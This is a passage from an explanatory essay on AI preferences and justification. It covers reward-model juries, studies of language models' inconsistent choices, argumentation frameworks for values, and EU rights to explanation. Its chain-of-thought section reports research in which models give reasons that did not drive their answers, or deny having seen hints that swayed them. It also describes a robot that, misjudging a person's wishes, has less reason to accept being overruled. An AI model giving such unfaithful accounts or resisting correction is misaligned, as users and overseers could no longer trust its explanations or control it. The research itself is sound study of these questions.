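As a remedy, Wang proposes giving the program several reward models with slightly different weights and letting it form a preference only when all of them rank the options the same way. The idea comes from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare a person's permissible rankings to a jury in the person's head. With the buyer's two sets of weights, the program rejects the downtown house and reports that it can't rank the other two. A $20,000 discount doesn't change this. Both sets of weights favor the village house only when its price falls below about $119,000.

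Machine-learning engineers often have several models vote to get a more accurate answer. Here the user wants to know about the disagreement itself. Wang presents the remedy as a concept, without testing it, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single score.

Someone still has to choose the jurors, and that choice affects how many gaps the program finds. It will find almost none if the jurors' weights are nearly identical, and gaps almost everywhere if the weights vary widely. The program will also rarely report indifference between options that differ, because a tie under one set of weights usually disappears under another, so it would describe a buyer who was indifferent between two homes as unable to rank them.

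The jurors could also disagree because the designers included several sets of weights without knowing which one was correct. Wang distinguishes the proposal from robust optimisation, a method that guards against errors about a single correct set of weights. But the two differ in why the designers chose those weights, and the program's output would be the same. A user who learns only that the jurors disagree can't tell whether more research would settle the matter.

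### Are language models making a choice?

Wang doesn't apply the argument directly to language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one) and don't explicitly score options on each aspect. A model that recommends Lisbon over Barcelona has no aim of its own to eat seafood or save money. Wang regards it as an adviser, or as playing the part of a decision-maker, even if it can take actions.

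Developers train language models to meet several aims at once, such as accuracy and safety, but they usually combine those aims into one reward, so the trade-offs are made during training, before any user asks a question. A model can easily write that a choice is hard. Wang doubts that writing this amounts to identifying unranked options, and argues that studies of models' choices haven't shown that models can identify them. Many of those studies assume that a model either prefers one option or is indifferent.

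The distinction between choosing and playing a part matters less to someone who has let a model book their holiday, because they will end up in Lisbon or Barcelona either way. They may only want to know whether the model will book without asking when nothing they have told it favours either city, and experiments can test that.

### One scale or several?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) fitted a single noisy utility scale to language models' choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, describe the assumption behind this method. Each outcome has a fixed score, and the model chooses A over B if

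score A + noise A > score B + noise B

This approach treats inconsistent choices as noise around a single ranking, and it cannot represent unranked outcomes. If a model chose each of two unranked outcomes half the time, they would receive the same score, as if the model were indifferent between them.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested whether models' choices fit any utility function. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single letter. The table gives the scores of six of the models, where 1 is perfect.

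| | Answers with a letter on offer | Treats identical portfolios alike | Ranks transitively | Ignores an inferior third portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
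| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |

Buchanan and Foster call the first column completeness, but it measures only the probability that the model gives one of the permitted answers. A model that picked A or B at random would get a perfect score. The larger Llama model scored 0.758 because it put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens. The score drops in the same way whether a model starts to decline the choice or merely puts an asterisk before its letter.

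The second column comes from offering a model the same portfolio twice, under the labels A and B. A model that splits its choices evenly scores 1, and one that always picks the same label scores 0. GPT-4o's score means it picked one label more than 99% of the time. The model should clearly be indifferent between identical portfolios, yet its choices look like a strong preference. So uneven splits are not reliable evidence of a preference, and Wang says the same of even splits as evidence of a gap.

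Buchanan and Foster note that this bias does not harm an investor, because both labels stand for the same portfolio. But if a model ranks two different portfolios nearly equally, the listing order could decide which one the investor gets. For the other tests, the researchers showed each pair in both orders and corrected for position. The models then ranked portfolios almost transitively. Adding an inferior third portfolio changed how strongly many models favoured one of the original two, but the ranking was fairly stable.

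All twelve models avoided risk, though to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster summarised each model's attitude with the formula

value = return − β × (standard deviation² + return²)

where a higher β means more aversion to risk. Suppose one portfolio has a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and another has 12% and 35%. The formula favours the safer portfolio if β is above about 0.0044. GPT-4o, with a β of 0.007, should choose the safer one, and the smaller Qwen 3 model, with 0.003, the riskier one. Since the prompt doesn't say how much risk the investor will accept, neither choice follows from it. The models supplied the missing preference themselves.

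Chawla and colleagues tested the single-scale assumption more strictly. They gave seven models four tasks with 50 items each. The models had to say which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each model compared every pair in both orders and under four wordings.

If choices come from one scale with independent noise, they must satisfy a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if a model chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. A model that chose A over C only 70% of the time would violate the condition, although its usual choices would still rank A first, B second and C third. Buchanan and Foster checked only whether models' usual choices were consistent in this way, so models with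 high transitivity scores could still violate the stricter condition often.

Chawla and colleagues rejected the single-scale assumption in nearly all their tests, and still found violations when they kept the wording and order fixed. Some violations were cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Other violations were tiny, such as those of Qwen 3.6 when comparing cities.

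They then fitted a model in which the language model randomly draws one of several rankings for each answer and follows it, with some noise. Of the 28 combinations of language model and task, nine needed only one ranking and the rest needed more. Using several rankings generally predicted choices between new pairs at least as well as using one, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

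This resembles Wang's jury, except that one juror drawn at random gives the verdict and the others don't have to agree. A user who asks once gets a definite answer and no sign that asking again might produce the opposite one.

However, some of the rankings may be unreasonable. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the nineteenth-largest city in the United States, third in two of its rankings and forty-first in the main one, which is confusion about a fact. A program that declined to choose whenever its rankings disagreed would treat this error as a missing preference. Multiple rankings also don't explain every violation. Gemma 4's moral choices failed the single-scale test, but the researchers found only one ranking when they fitted those choices.

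### Rankings that appear after averaging

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found less order in models' moral judgments. They showed five models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was worse. Each act described violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical wellbeing. Each model judged twelve sets of the 21 possible pairs of principles, at six levels of severity and in two orders.

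| Standard | Sets that met it, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| For every pair, the model follows one ranking at least half the time | 36 |
| For every pair, it follows one ranking at least 90% of the time | 8 |
| Its choices fit a mixture of several rankings | 13 |

GPT-5.2 accounted for six of the eight sets that met the 90% standard. Reversing the order of the descriptions changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong, but ranked it second from last after the reversal.

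Few sets fit a mixture, which seems to conflict with Chawla and colleagues' results. The apparent conflict is partly due to different standards. Chawla and colleagues compared how well one ranking predicted choices with how well several rankings did, whereas Wasson and colleagues required an exact fit.

Averaging may also be responsible. Suppose a model always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A when it sees the options in one order, and makes the opposite choices in the other order. No mixture of rankings could produce either set of choices. But averaged over both orders, the model chooses each option half the time in every pair, as if it followed the ranking A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half.

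Something like this happened when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's twelve sets. For four of the five models, the averaged answers fitted both a single ranking and a mixture, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Chawla and colleagues fitted their rankings to answers pooled over wordings and orders, so pooling may have produced some of those rankings. Their rejection of a single scale is more secure, because they also checked it without pooling.

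### What a forced choice leaves out

Wasson and colleagues told the models to respond with only a number. Gemini sometimes gave a little probability to words such as "Both" or "Neither", but never more than 0.074%. Since it had been told not to give such answers, this doesn't mean that Gemini always had a preference. Models in the portfolio experiment were also allowed to answer only A or B, so a model with no basis for choosing could have followed an arbitrary rule, such as taking the higher return, and made perfectly transitive choices.

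Letting models reason before they answer may make their choices more consistent without making them more likely to notice when no preference is determined. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and found that models that reasoned first satisfied these axioms more often. But completeness requires a ranking of every pair of options, so a model that honestly left two options unranked would violate it.

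In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave models someone's preferences and asked questions whose answers those preferences might or might not determine. In the main experiment, the models could reply in any form, so they could say that a question had no determinate answer.

Some questions compared bundles of items. Suppose we know only that a buyer prefers a central house to a large one and a large house to a quiet one. We can't tell whether they would prefer a house that is only central or one that is both large and quiet. The buyer in Dietrich and List's model had these preferences and preferred the large, quiet house, but another buyer might prefer the central one.

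All four models that Hosseini and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, answered nearly every such question by choosing the bundle with the best single item. They did so even when that bundle contained only one item and the other contained twenty. They would therefore choose the central house, which is wrong for this buyer. The models seldom said they were assuming this rule, and giving them credit when they did barely changed the overall results.

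Some models were also too quick to say that no ranking was determined. In another task, Hosseini and colleagues gave the models a list of comparisons and asked whether one item ranked above another. The answer was determined if a chain of comparisons connected the two. Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave a ranking when no chain existed, or objected that the input was faulty. GPT-5.2 and the open model OSS-120B stopped searching too early and called items incomparable even when a chain connected them, which partly explains why they did well on the undetermined questions.

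Models reported gaps more often when the possible answers included "there is not enough information to decide." This option helped Gemini with the chains, but it also led Claude to choose it when a chain existed. A fair test therefore has to include both questions with a chain and questions without one.

These questions are about what follows from the information given. The buyer may have a definite preference between the two houses but not have mentioned it. A model can't tell whether they have one, but in either case it should ask instead of assuming a rule.

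### Can behaviour reveal a missing preference?

Wang argues that we can't clearly distinguish unranked options from equal or uncertain ones by looking only at choices. This is partly right, since neither a single choice nor an even split over many choices distinguishes them. But we can also alter the options slightly and see whether the choices change.

Suppose a program has the two utility functions we used earlier to describe a buyer with a gap. They disagree about the downtown and village houses unless the downtown price rises or falls by $20,000 or more. If the program picks one of the functions at random each time someone asks, it will choose the downtown house half the time at every price in between. A program with a single noisy utility function that was indifferent at the original price would choose the downtown house more often as its price fell. Repeated choices at different prices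 can therefore rule out indifference.

The same flat stretch could appear if the program always chose the first house when the two were close, and we averaged over both orders. We could detect this by looking at each order separately. The flat stretch could also appear if the program was uncertain which function was correct and guessed. If the uncertainty is about a fact, we can supply the fact and ask again. Telling DeepSeek Denver's population should settle where Denver belongs, but how much the buyer should care about comfort can't be settled by any fact about the houses.

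We can also let the model answer that two options are equal, that it can't rank them, or that it needs more information. The small-improvement test can check the first two answers. If the model asks for a fact, that fact should affect its choice. A model that passed these checks on many new choices could identify gaps, at least in the sense that matters to someone delegating a choice.

These checks still can't distinguish an agent with no ranking from one whose true ranking nobody could ever discover. But that is hard with people too, and philosophers who know everything about Sartre's student still disagree about which description fits him. Wang's objection is more convincing as a warning about experiments that offer only two answers than as a limit on what any behaviour could show.

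Wang would add that a model that labels hard choices correctly may only be predicting what people would say. This matters if we want a model that deliberates as a person does, but less if, like the traveller, we only need it to ask before it books. Wang also objects that the training data would be hard to collect, because people rarely distinguish between having no ranking and being indifferent. Experts could label the choices instead, but their answers might not represent everyone else's.

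### Learning from forced comparisons

The same problem arises when developers train a model on human judgments. In a common method, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. When a person picks an answer, the developers can't tell whether the person preferred it or picked it arbitrarily.

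Suppose a reward model is trained on the choices of a buyer who has a gap, and who compares the houses many times and must always pick one. The buyer chooses the discounted downtown house over the same house at full price 95% of the time, and the other 5% are slips. They haven't ranked the village house against either version, so they choose at random between it and either one. Reward models commonly predict choices from scores with the formula that Brown and Young used for objects in a maze. The best-fitting scores here are about 0.66 for the discounted downtown house, 0 for the village house and –0.66 for the full-price downtown house.

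| Comparison | How often the buyer picks the first | What the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted downtown house or full-price downtown house | 95% | 79% |
| Discounted downtown house or village house | 50% | 66% |
| Full-price downtown house or village house | 50% | 34% |

The scores put the village house between the two versions of the downtown house, although the buyer has no such ranking. They also imply that the buyer would turn down a discount about a fifth of the time, which overstates the buyer's carelessness. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because no single set of scores can reproduce all three percentages.

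Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove a general result of this kind. They consider a robot that learns a person's utility function from the person's choices and then decides whether to act or to leave the decision to the person. A person who has to choose between options they can't compare may choose differently on different occasions. A robot that assumes complete preferences will then treat them as imperfectly rational.

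This could affect how much control the person keeps. Benavoli and colleagues show that the robot will always leave a fully rational person in charge. If the person seems less than fully rational, the robot will remain under their supervision only if it accounts for its uncertainty about what they want. A robot that is too sure of what the buyer wants, and wrongly treats their random picks in those comparisons as mistakes, has less reason to let them overrule it.

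Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the learner must stop assuming that people's preferences are complete. Developers could start by letting people say they can't compare two answers. Wang doubts that most people could use this option reliably, since they would have to distinguish having no ranking from being indifferent or simply unsure. People also reverse their choices for other reasons, including how the question is asked, as in the experiments with bets. But developers could ask for repeated comparisons like those in the table, using an answer, a slightly improved version of it and a rival. This would take more of people's time, but they could make all three comparisons without knowing about unranked options.

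## What must an artificial agent have in order to justify a choice?

A program could choose a house for the buyer using scores from a reward model trained on forced comparisons. But if the buyer asked why the village house ranked above the full-price downtown house, the program could only report that the village house scored 0 and the downtown house scored –0.66, which restates the ranking without giving a reason the buyer could dispute.

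A weighted sum is more helpful because the buyer can examine its parts. If the current home beats the village house by 0.52 to 0.51, the buyer can see that price had a weight of 0.4 and object that this is too high. But the buyer might also object that the comfort scores ignore parking, or that the program's estimate of the village's noise is too low. To justify a choice to other people, an agent has to let them dispute what a value such as comfort means, whether an outcome serves that value, and how the value ranks against others.

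Van der Weide and colleagues designed their method to allow all of these disputes. An earlier approach, by Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, used a function that recorded whether each possible change of situation promoted a value, demoted it or did neither. Ten situations and three values require 3 × 10², or 300, entries. If two agents disagree about whether moving downtown would be fun, each can only cite its own entry.

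### From values to arguments

In van der Weide and colleagues' method, a value is a way of ordering outcomes. Comfort, for example, orders houses from the least to the most comfortable. The buyer's overall preference is also an ordering, but one that it doesn't yet have. It works towards that ordering in five steps:

1. It names the values it cares about, which are low cost, fun and comfort.
2. It breaks each value down until it reaches aspects on the broker's sheet. Cost depends on the price. Fun depends on centrality, because the buyer goes out with friends more often if it lives near the centre, and centrality depends on the neighbourhood. Comfort depends on size and quietness.
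3. It orders the possible entries for each aspect. For quietness, the village comes first, then the suburb, then downtown.
4. It turns these orderings into arguments for preferring one house to another.
5. It works out which arguments conflict and uses the priorities among its values to decide which ones succeed.

The links between aspects and values are rules of thumb. For example, a more central house *tends* to be more fun. An opponent can attack an argument that uses this rule by denying a premise ("that street isn't central"), arguing for the opposite conclusion, or pointing to an exception ("the bars there have closed").

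Breaking values down also shows why two agents disagree. Van der Weide and colleagues describe a second buyer who has just won the lottery, doesn't care about cost and owns a car. This buyer also wants fun and comfort, but finds it fun to be close to nature and counts parking as part of comfort. The two buyers could agree that fun matters and still disagree about buying downtown, and each could explain their reasons to the other.

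The first buyer has three arguments about whether to stay put or move downtown.

| Value | Argument | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Staying costs nothing and the downtown house costs $220,000 | Stay |
| Fun | Downtown is more central, and central houses are more fun | Move |
| Comfort | The suburb is quieter, and quiet houses are more comfortable | Stay |

The argument from fun conflicts with the other two, so it attacks them and they attack it. An attack fails if its target rests on a more important value. This buyer ranks cost above fun and fun above comfort, so the argument from fun defeats the argument from comfort but is itself defeated by the argument from cost. Because the argument from fun is rejected, the argument from comfort is acceptable again. The two remaining arguments favour staying, so the buyer can justify preferring its present home to the downtown house. If it had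 ranked fun first, the argument from fun would have defeated both of the others, and the buyer would have moved.

### A difference of one dollar

Van der Weide and colleagues point out a flaw in their own method. If cost is more important than centrality, a suburban house beats a downtown house that costs $1 more, however much more central the downtown house is. The flaw also affects their main example. Staying costs the buyer nothing, so when cost comes first, the argument for staying defeats every argument for a house with a price.

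*Arguing for Decisions* (Bonet and Geffner, 1996) uses similarly strict priorities. In one example, someone going out for the newspaper decides whether to take an umbrella. Getting the paper matters most, then staying dry, then not carrying anything. If rain is plausible, the person takes the umbrella and can explain why in a sentence. But the model contains no amounts, so the person would take the umbrella even if it weighed twenty kilos and the rain was only a drizzle. Bonet and Geffner say that the model is no substitute for decision theory and that strict priorities are not always reasonable. They intend it for simple decisions that people find easy to explain. These may be easy to explain partly because the amounts hardly matter.

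Van der Weide and colleagues suggest taking distances into account, so that an argument from a $1 difference would be weaker than one from a $100,000 difference. But to compare a distance in price with a distance in centrality, the buyer needs something like the weights in an additive model, which it may not have.

The buyer can also set goals, mainly as a quick way to check new houses. It is satisfied with its present 60 square metres and can borrow at most $200,000. It cares a lot about centrality, so it aims for the most central location available, downtown. It cares less about quiet and would accept a suburb or a village.

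| Goal | Present home | Downtown house | Village house |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 60 square metres | yes | no | yes |
| At most $200,000 | yes | no | yes |
| Downtown | no | yes | no |
| In a suburb or village | yes | no | yes |

If the buyer uses goals, a dollar matters only when it moves a house's price across the limit. But goals discard a lot of information. The present home is free and the village house has 40 more square metres, but both meet the same three goals, so the goals give no reason to choose one over the other. The buyer would also have to justify each threshold. Van der Weide and colleagues mention some possible grounds, such as being better than the current situation or than what others achieve, but leave the question open.

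### Where do the priorities come from?

The method assumes the buyer has already ranked its values. But a buyer that can't say whether it prefers the village house may also not know whether cost matters more to it than comfort.

*Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) introduced the idea that priorities decide which attacks succeed. Bench-Capon calls a person or group with a particular ranking of values an *audience*. Two people may value both equality and enterprise, and agree that higher taxes promote equality and lower taxes promote enterprise, but still disagree about taxes because they rank the two values differently.

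Even so, Bench-Capon shows that every audience should accept some arguments. Suppose someone argues for the village house because it is comfortable, and a critic objects that it costs a lot to heat. Someone else replies that its new boiler makes heating cheap. The objection and the reply are both about cost, so the reply succeeds whatever the audience's priorities. If nobody can answer the reply, people who put cost first and people who put comfort first should both accept the original argument. So an agent can sometimes justify a choice without ranking its values.

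When an agent does need a ranking of its values, it may have to work one out during the argument. Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007), in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, argue that no agent can say how its values rank without a particular context, so priorities must be a product of reasoning about what to do, not an input to it. They take this idea from the philosopher John Searle and describe a dialogue that produces the priorities.

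The agent first sorts the arguments into those it wants to accept, those it wants to reject and those it doesn't mind either way. An opponent then attacks the ones it wants to accept. To commit itself as little as possible, the agent answers each attack, if it can, with another argument that defeats the attacking argument without ranking any values. Otherwise it may declare that one value is more important than another, and it must keep to that ranking for the rest of the dialogue. Bench-Capon and colleagues prove that if any consistent ranking of the values can support the arguments the agent wants, some dialogue of this kind will produce one.

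A well-known legal puzzle illustrates how justifying a choice can require ranking values. Hal and Carla are diabetic. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die unless he takes some from Carla's house without her permission. Suppose both have money, and we want to conclude that Hal may take the insulin but must compensate her. An opponent objects that taking it would cost Carla money, so we have to rank Hal's life above Carla's wealth. The opponent then objects that compensating her would cost Hal money, so we have to rank Carla's life above Hal's wealth. If Hal instead wants to take the insulin without paying, he has to rank his own wealth above Carla's.

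Choosing a conclusion first and then finding the priorities that support it resembles rationalising, but the dialogue makes Hal state what he would have to believe, and other people can then hold him to it. The house buyer could test itself in this way. If it wants to move to the village, it has to answer the argument from cost by ranking either fun or comfort above cost. If it chooses fun, it will also have to prefer a $440,000 penthouse in the centre to the village house, at least on fun and cost. If it finds that absurd, it should cite comfort instead, or stay where it is.

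This check works best within one dispute. If priorities depend on context, Hal can say the next case is different, and we can't tell from the dialogue whether he is right.

### Priorities that change with the situation

*CAVA* (McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) extends van der Weide and colleagues' method by stating in advance how priorities depend on context. Its example is a garden sprinkler with two values, keeping the garden watered and saving water. Keeping the garden watered normally matters more, so in dry weather the argument that turning the sprinkler on will water the garden defeats the argument that leaving it off will save water. When it rains, the garden gets watered either way, and a rule for rainy weather removes the priority. Leaving the sprinkler off then serves both values, so CAVA recommends it.

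CAVA doesn't require an agent to rank all its values. If the designers in this example had set no priority for dry weather, CAVA would accept one argument for turning the sprinkler on and another for leaving it off, and would show that neither option serves both values. A gardener could then see that the agent's priorities didn't settle the choice, and which value each option would fail to serve. Language models often don't report this. But CAVA can't separately record that two values are equally important, so the gardener couldn't tell whether the values were tied or unranked.

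McKinlay and colleagues also wrote the rule that rain changes the sprinkler's priorities; the sprinkler doesn't infer it. If they had encoded only that rain waters the garden, and had left the priority in place, the argument for turning the sprinkler on would still have defeated the argument from saving water. By CAVA's definitions, the sprinkler could then have either turned on or stayed off in the rain, because CAVA compares the two values without first checking whether the options differ on the more important one.

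When two contexts apply and their rules conflict, the more specific context takes precedence. For example, a rule for rain during a drought would override a rule for rain. But if neither context is more specific, CAVA can't combine them. For instance, the designers might have included one rule for rain and another for newly sown grass without considering rain on newly sown grass.

### Conflicts that nobody anticipated

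In *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, Jones, Wray and Laird (2025) ask what an agent needs to know when its rules, orders and goals conflict in ways its designers didn't foresee. They argue that the agent must recognise that the conflict is new, identify what kind it is, look for relevant information, choose among possible responses, and check whether the response worked.

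They worked out the details by simulating an unmanned naval ship. In one simulation, the ship has an urgent order to return to base, and discovers 20 nautical miles from port that a sailor has fallen overboard. It can turn back to search, but may run out of fuel. Its first policy weighed the value of a rescue against the value of returning. In some runs, the ship found the sailor and then left the sailor behind because fuel was low. Most people would consider this indefensible, because they think rescue is a duty once someone is in sight. Under another policy, the ship gave up the search when fuel ran low but never abandoned a sailor it had spotted. Across 1,000 simulated cases, this policy did almost as well as the first on both rescues and returns.

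In another simulation, pirates attack four merchant ships at once, and the naval ship can reach only one in time. Ranking its orders doesn't help it choose, because all four options fall under the same order, to stop pirates. The naval ship did best when it considered both the likely ransom for each merchant ship and the chance of arriving in time, and worse when it went to the nearest ship or the one with the highest ransom.

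From these and similar cases, Jones and colleagues derive seven kinds of knowledge.

| What the agent has to know | Example |
|---|---|
| How people understand each rule, and when another understanding fits | Treating the order to stop pirates as a matter of expected losses when it can't stop them all |
| Preferences that depend on details of the situation | Never leaving a sailor once it has spotted them |
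| What else its equipment could do | Using an aerial drone meant for tracking lifeboats to mark a drifting object, and dealing with the pirates first |
| How the situation has changed | Some merchant ships now have water cannons and can defend themselves |
| How reliable its information is | Trusting a memo from command more than a post on social media |
| What kind of conflict it faces | Too little time for everything, as opposed to two rules that contradict each other |
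| Whether a consideration would help to decide | Ignoring the ranking of orders when every option falls under the same order |

Jones and colleagues reviewed ten earlier approaches and found that none covered all seven kinds of knowledge. They say that an agent needs all seven, but that these may not be enough. The evidence that all seven are necessary is modest. Each scenario shows that one kind of knowledge helps in a case the researchers built to require it, and they didn't ask people which responses seemed reasonable. They also measured success against the pirates by the ransom avoided. Someone might object that the crews' safety matters more than money, and an agent would have to be able to answer that objection to justify its choice.

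### Reasons for a choice the person did not make

An agent could have all this knowledge and still give a reason that had nothing to do with its choice. Suppose the broker recommends the village house and says it's because the house is quiet. The house is quiet, and that gives the buyer a good reason to buy it. But if the broker actually recommended it for the commission, the buyer shouldn't expect the next house the broker recommends to be quiet too. To rely on an agent's future choices, we need to know whether the reasons it gives are the ones it acted on.

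People don't always justify their choices reliably. In an experiment by Johansson and colleagues, participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then usually handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it, but in 3 of 15 trials used a card trick to hand them the rejected one instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants didn't point out 87% of the switches at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some participants explained their choice by features that only the rejected face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that explanations for switched and real choices didn't differ noticeably in certainty, detail or emotion.

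Researchers call this effect *choice blindness* and have found it with jam and tea in a supermarket, among other things. But they disagree about how strong it is. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate how sympathetic 20 faces looked, then showed them some of their ratings with three points added or taken away. Participants missed nearly 41% of the changes. But when the researchers later revealed the trick and asked for the original ratings, participants gave the altered rating in only 3% of the trials.

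Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many participants notice the switch but say nothing, as they might think they pressed the wrong key or feel awkward about accusing the experimenter. The researchers showed 64 people pairs of pictures, switched 8 of the choices and measured their pupil size, because pupils widen with surprise. Pupils widened after the switches whether or not participants reported them, and participants often said later that they had noticed switches they hadn't mentioned.

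Grassi and colleagues consider this conclusive evidence that people detect switches without reporting them. It is good evidence that something registered, but a pupil can presumably widen without the person knowing why. Some comparisons also involved few people. In the first experiment, only 11 participants had usable data for switches they didn't report.

It matters little which explanation is right, though, to anyone who has to judge a justification. Even a participant who noticed the switch and politely explained the wrong choice gave reasons that hadn't produced any choice, and such reasons can't be distinguished from real ones by their wording. These experiments show that a fluent, detailed explanation is weak evidence that its reasons are the real ones, but they don't show that people also invent reasons for choices they really made.

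### Do language models report what drove their answers?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*, and they call it *faithful* if it reflects what determines the answer.

Researchers can test faithfulness by changing a question in a way that shouldn't affect the answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in multiple-choice questions. Models often changed their answers, then wrote plausible arguments for the new ones that didn't mention the order. In a 2025 study, Chen and colleagues put hints about the answer into the questions, and models often used the hints without mentioning them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some models wrote that they had not seen a hint that had demonstrably influenced their answer.

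Another way to test whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning is to interfere with that reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four such tests by Lanham and colleagues, who made the model answer without its reasoning, inserted a mistake into the reasoning, reworded it, or replaced it with meaningless filler. If a model gives the same answer after filler as after an argument, the answer probably didn't depend on the argument. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), later research found that models sometimes keep writing long after their answer is settled.

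Some evidence is more encouraging. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right, as with a long calculation. A study described in *Lie to Me* (2026) found that three models trained to reason, including DeepSeek-R1, were considerably more faithful than comparable models without that training. But the study tested only one kind of hint, in which the user suggests an answer, and newer models have replaced those three.

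Unlike a long calculation, choosing between houses doesn't require a model to write anything, so its written reasons may play no part in the choice. And since a question about preferences may have no correct answer, people can't rely on a wrong answer to spot a bad argument.

The buyer can still test a stated reason. *Position* (2026) describes a method in which researchers change the factor that a model called decisive and check whether its choice changes as the stated reasoning implies. Suppose a program picks the village house over the downtown house and gives quiet as the deciding factor. We can run the comparison again with the downtown street described as just as quiet. If the program still picks the village house, quiet wasn't decisive. Quiet may still have contributed, since the village house is also larger and cheaper, so the test checks only the claim that quiet was decisive. We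 should also change things the program didn't mention, such as the order of the houses, to see whether they affect the choice. Developers could also use such tests in training, by rewarding models whose choices change as their stated reasons imply.

In a program built on van der Weide and colleagues' method, the arguments produce the choice, so they explain it faithfully as long as the program acts on the result. McKinlay and colleagues make a similar case for CAVA over systems that learn values from examples. But somebody has to specify for such a program that centrality makes a house fun, and it can't take into account anything that nobody entered. A designer could use a language model to propose the arguments and a simple program to work out which of them succeed. The buyer could then inspect the arguments that led to the choice, but still wouldn't know why the model had proposed those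 arguments and left out others.

### What European law requires

The buyer will probably need a mortgage, and a bank may use software to decide whether to lend. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision about them is fully automated. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her to what extent different data would have changed the result could be. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has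 to submit the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right for people seriously affected by a decision that relied on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. They can ask whoever used the system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that this right also covers decisions in which a person took part.

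The date from which people can use this right is less clear. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has since postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for systems of this kind as 2 December 2027, but the postponement covers only chapter III, sections 1 to 3. Article 86 is in chapter IX, so its date appears to be unchanged. In *Digital Omnibus AI*, SRD Rechtsanwälte warns companies not to assume that every deadline has moved. However, the rules that define high-risk systems are among those postponed, so a bank might argue that the right has nothing to apply to until December 2027.

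The court's ruling already requires companies to describe the procedure they used, so a plausible story written afterwards doesn't satisfy it. A bank could comply by telling the buyer it would have approved the loan if the buyer had earned $5,000 more a year. The buyer could check the figure and correct any error in the data. But neither rule requires the bank to show that income deserves so much weight compared with, say, twenty years of paying rent on time.
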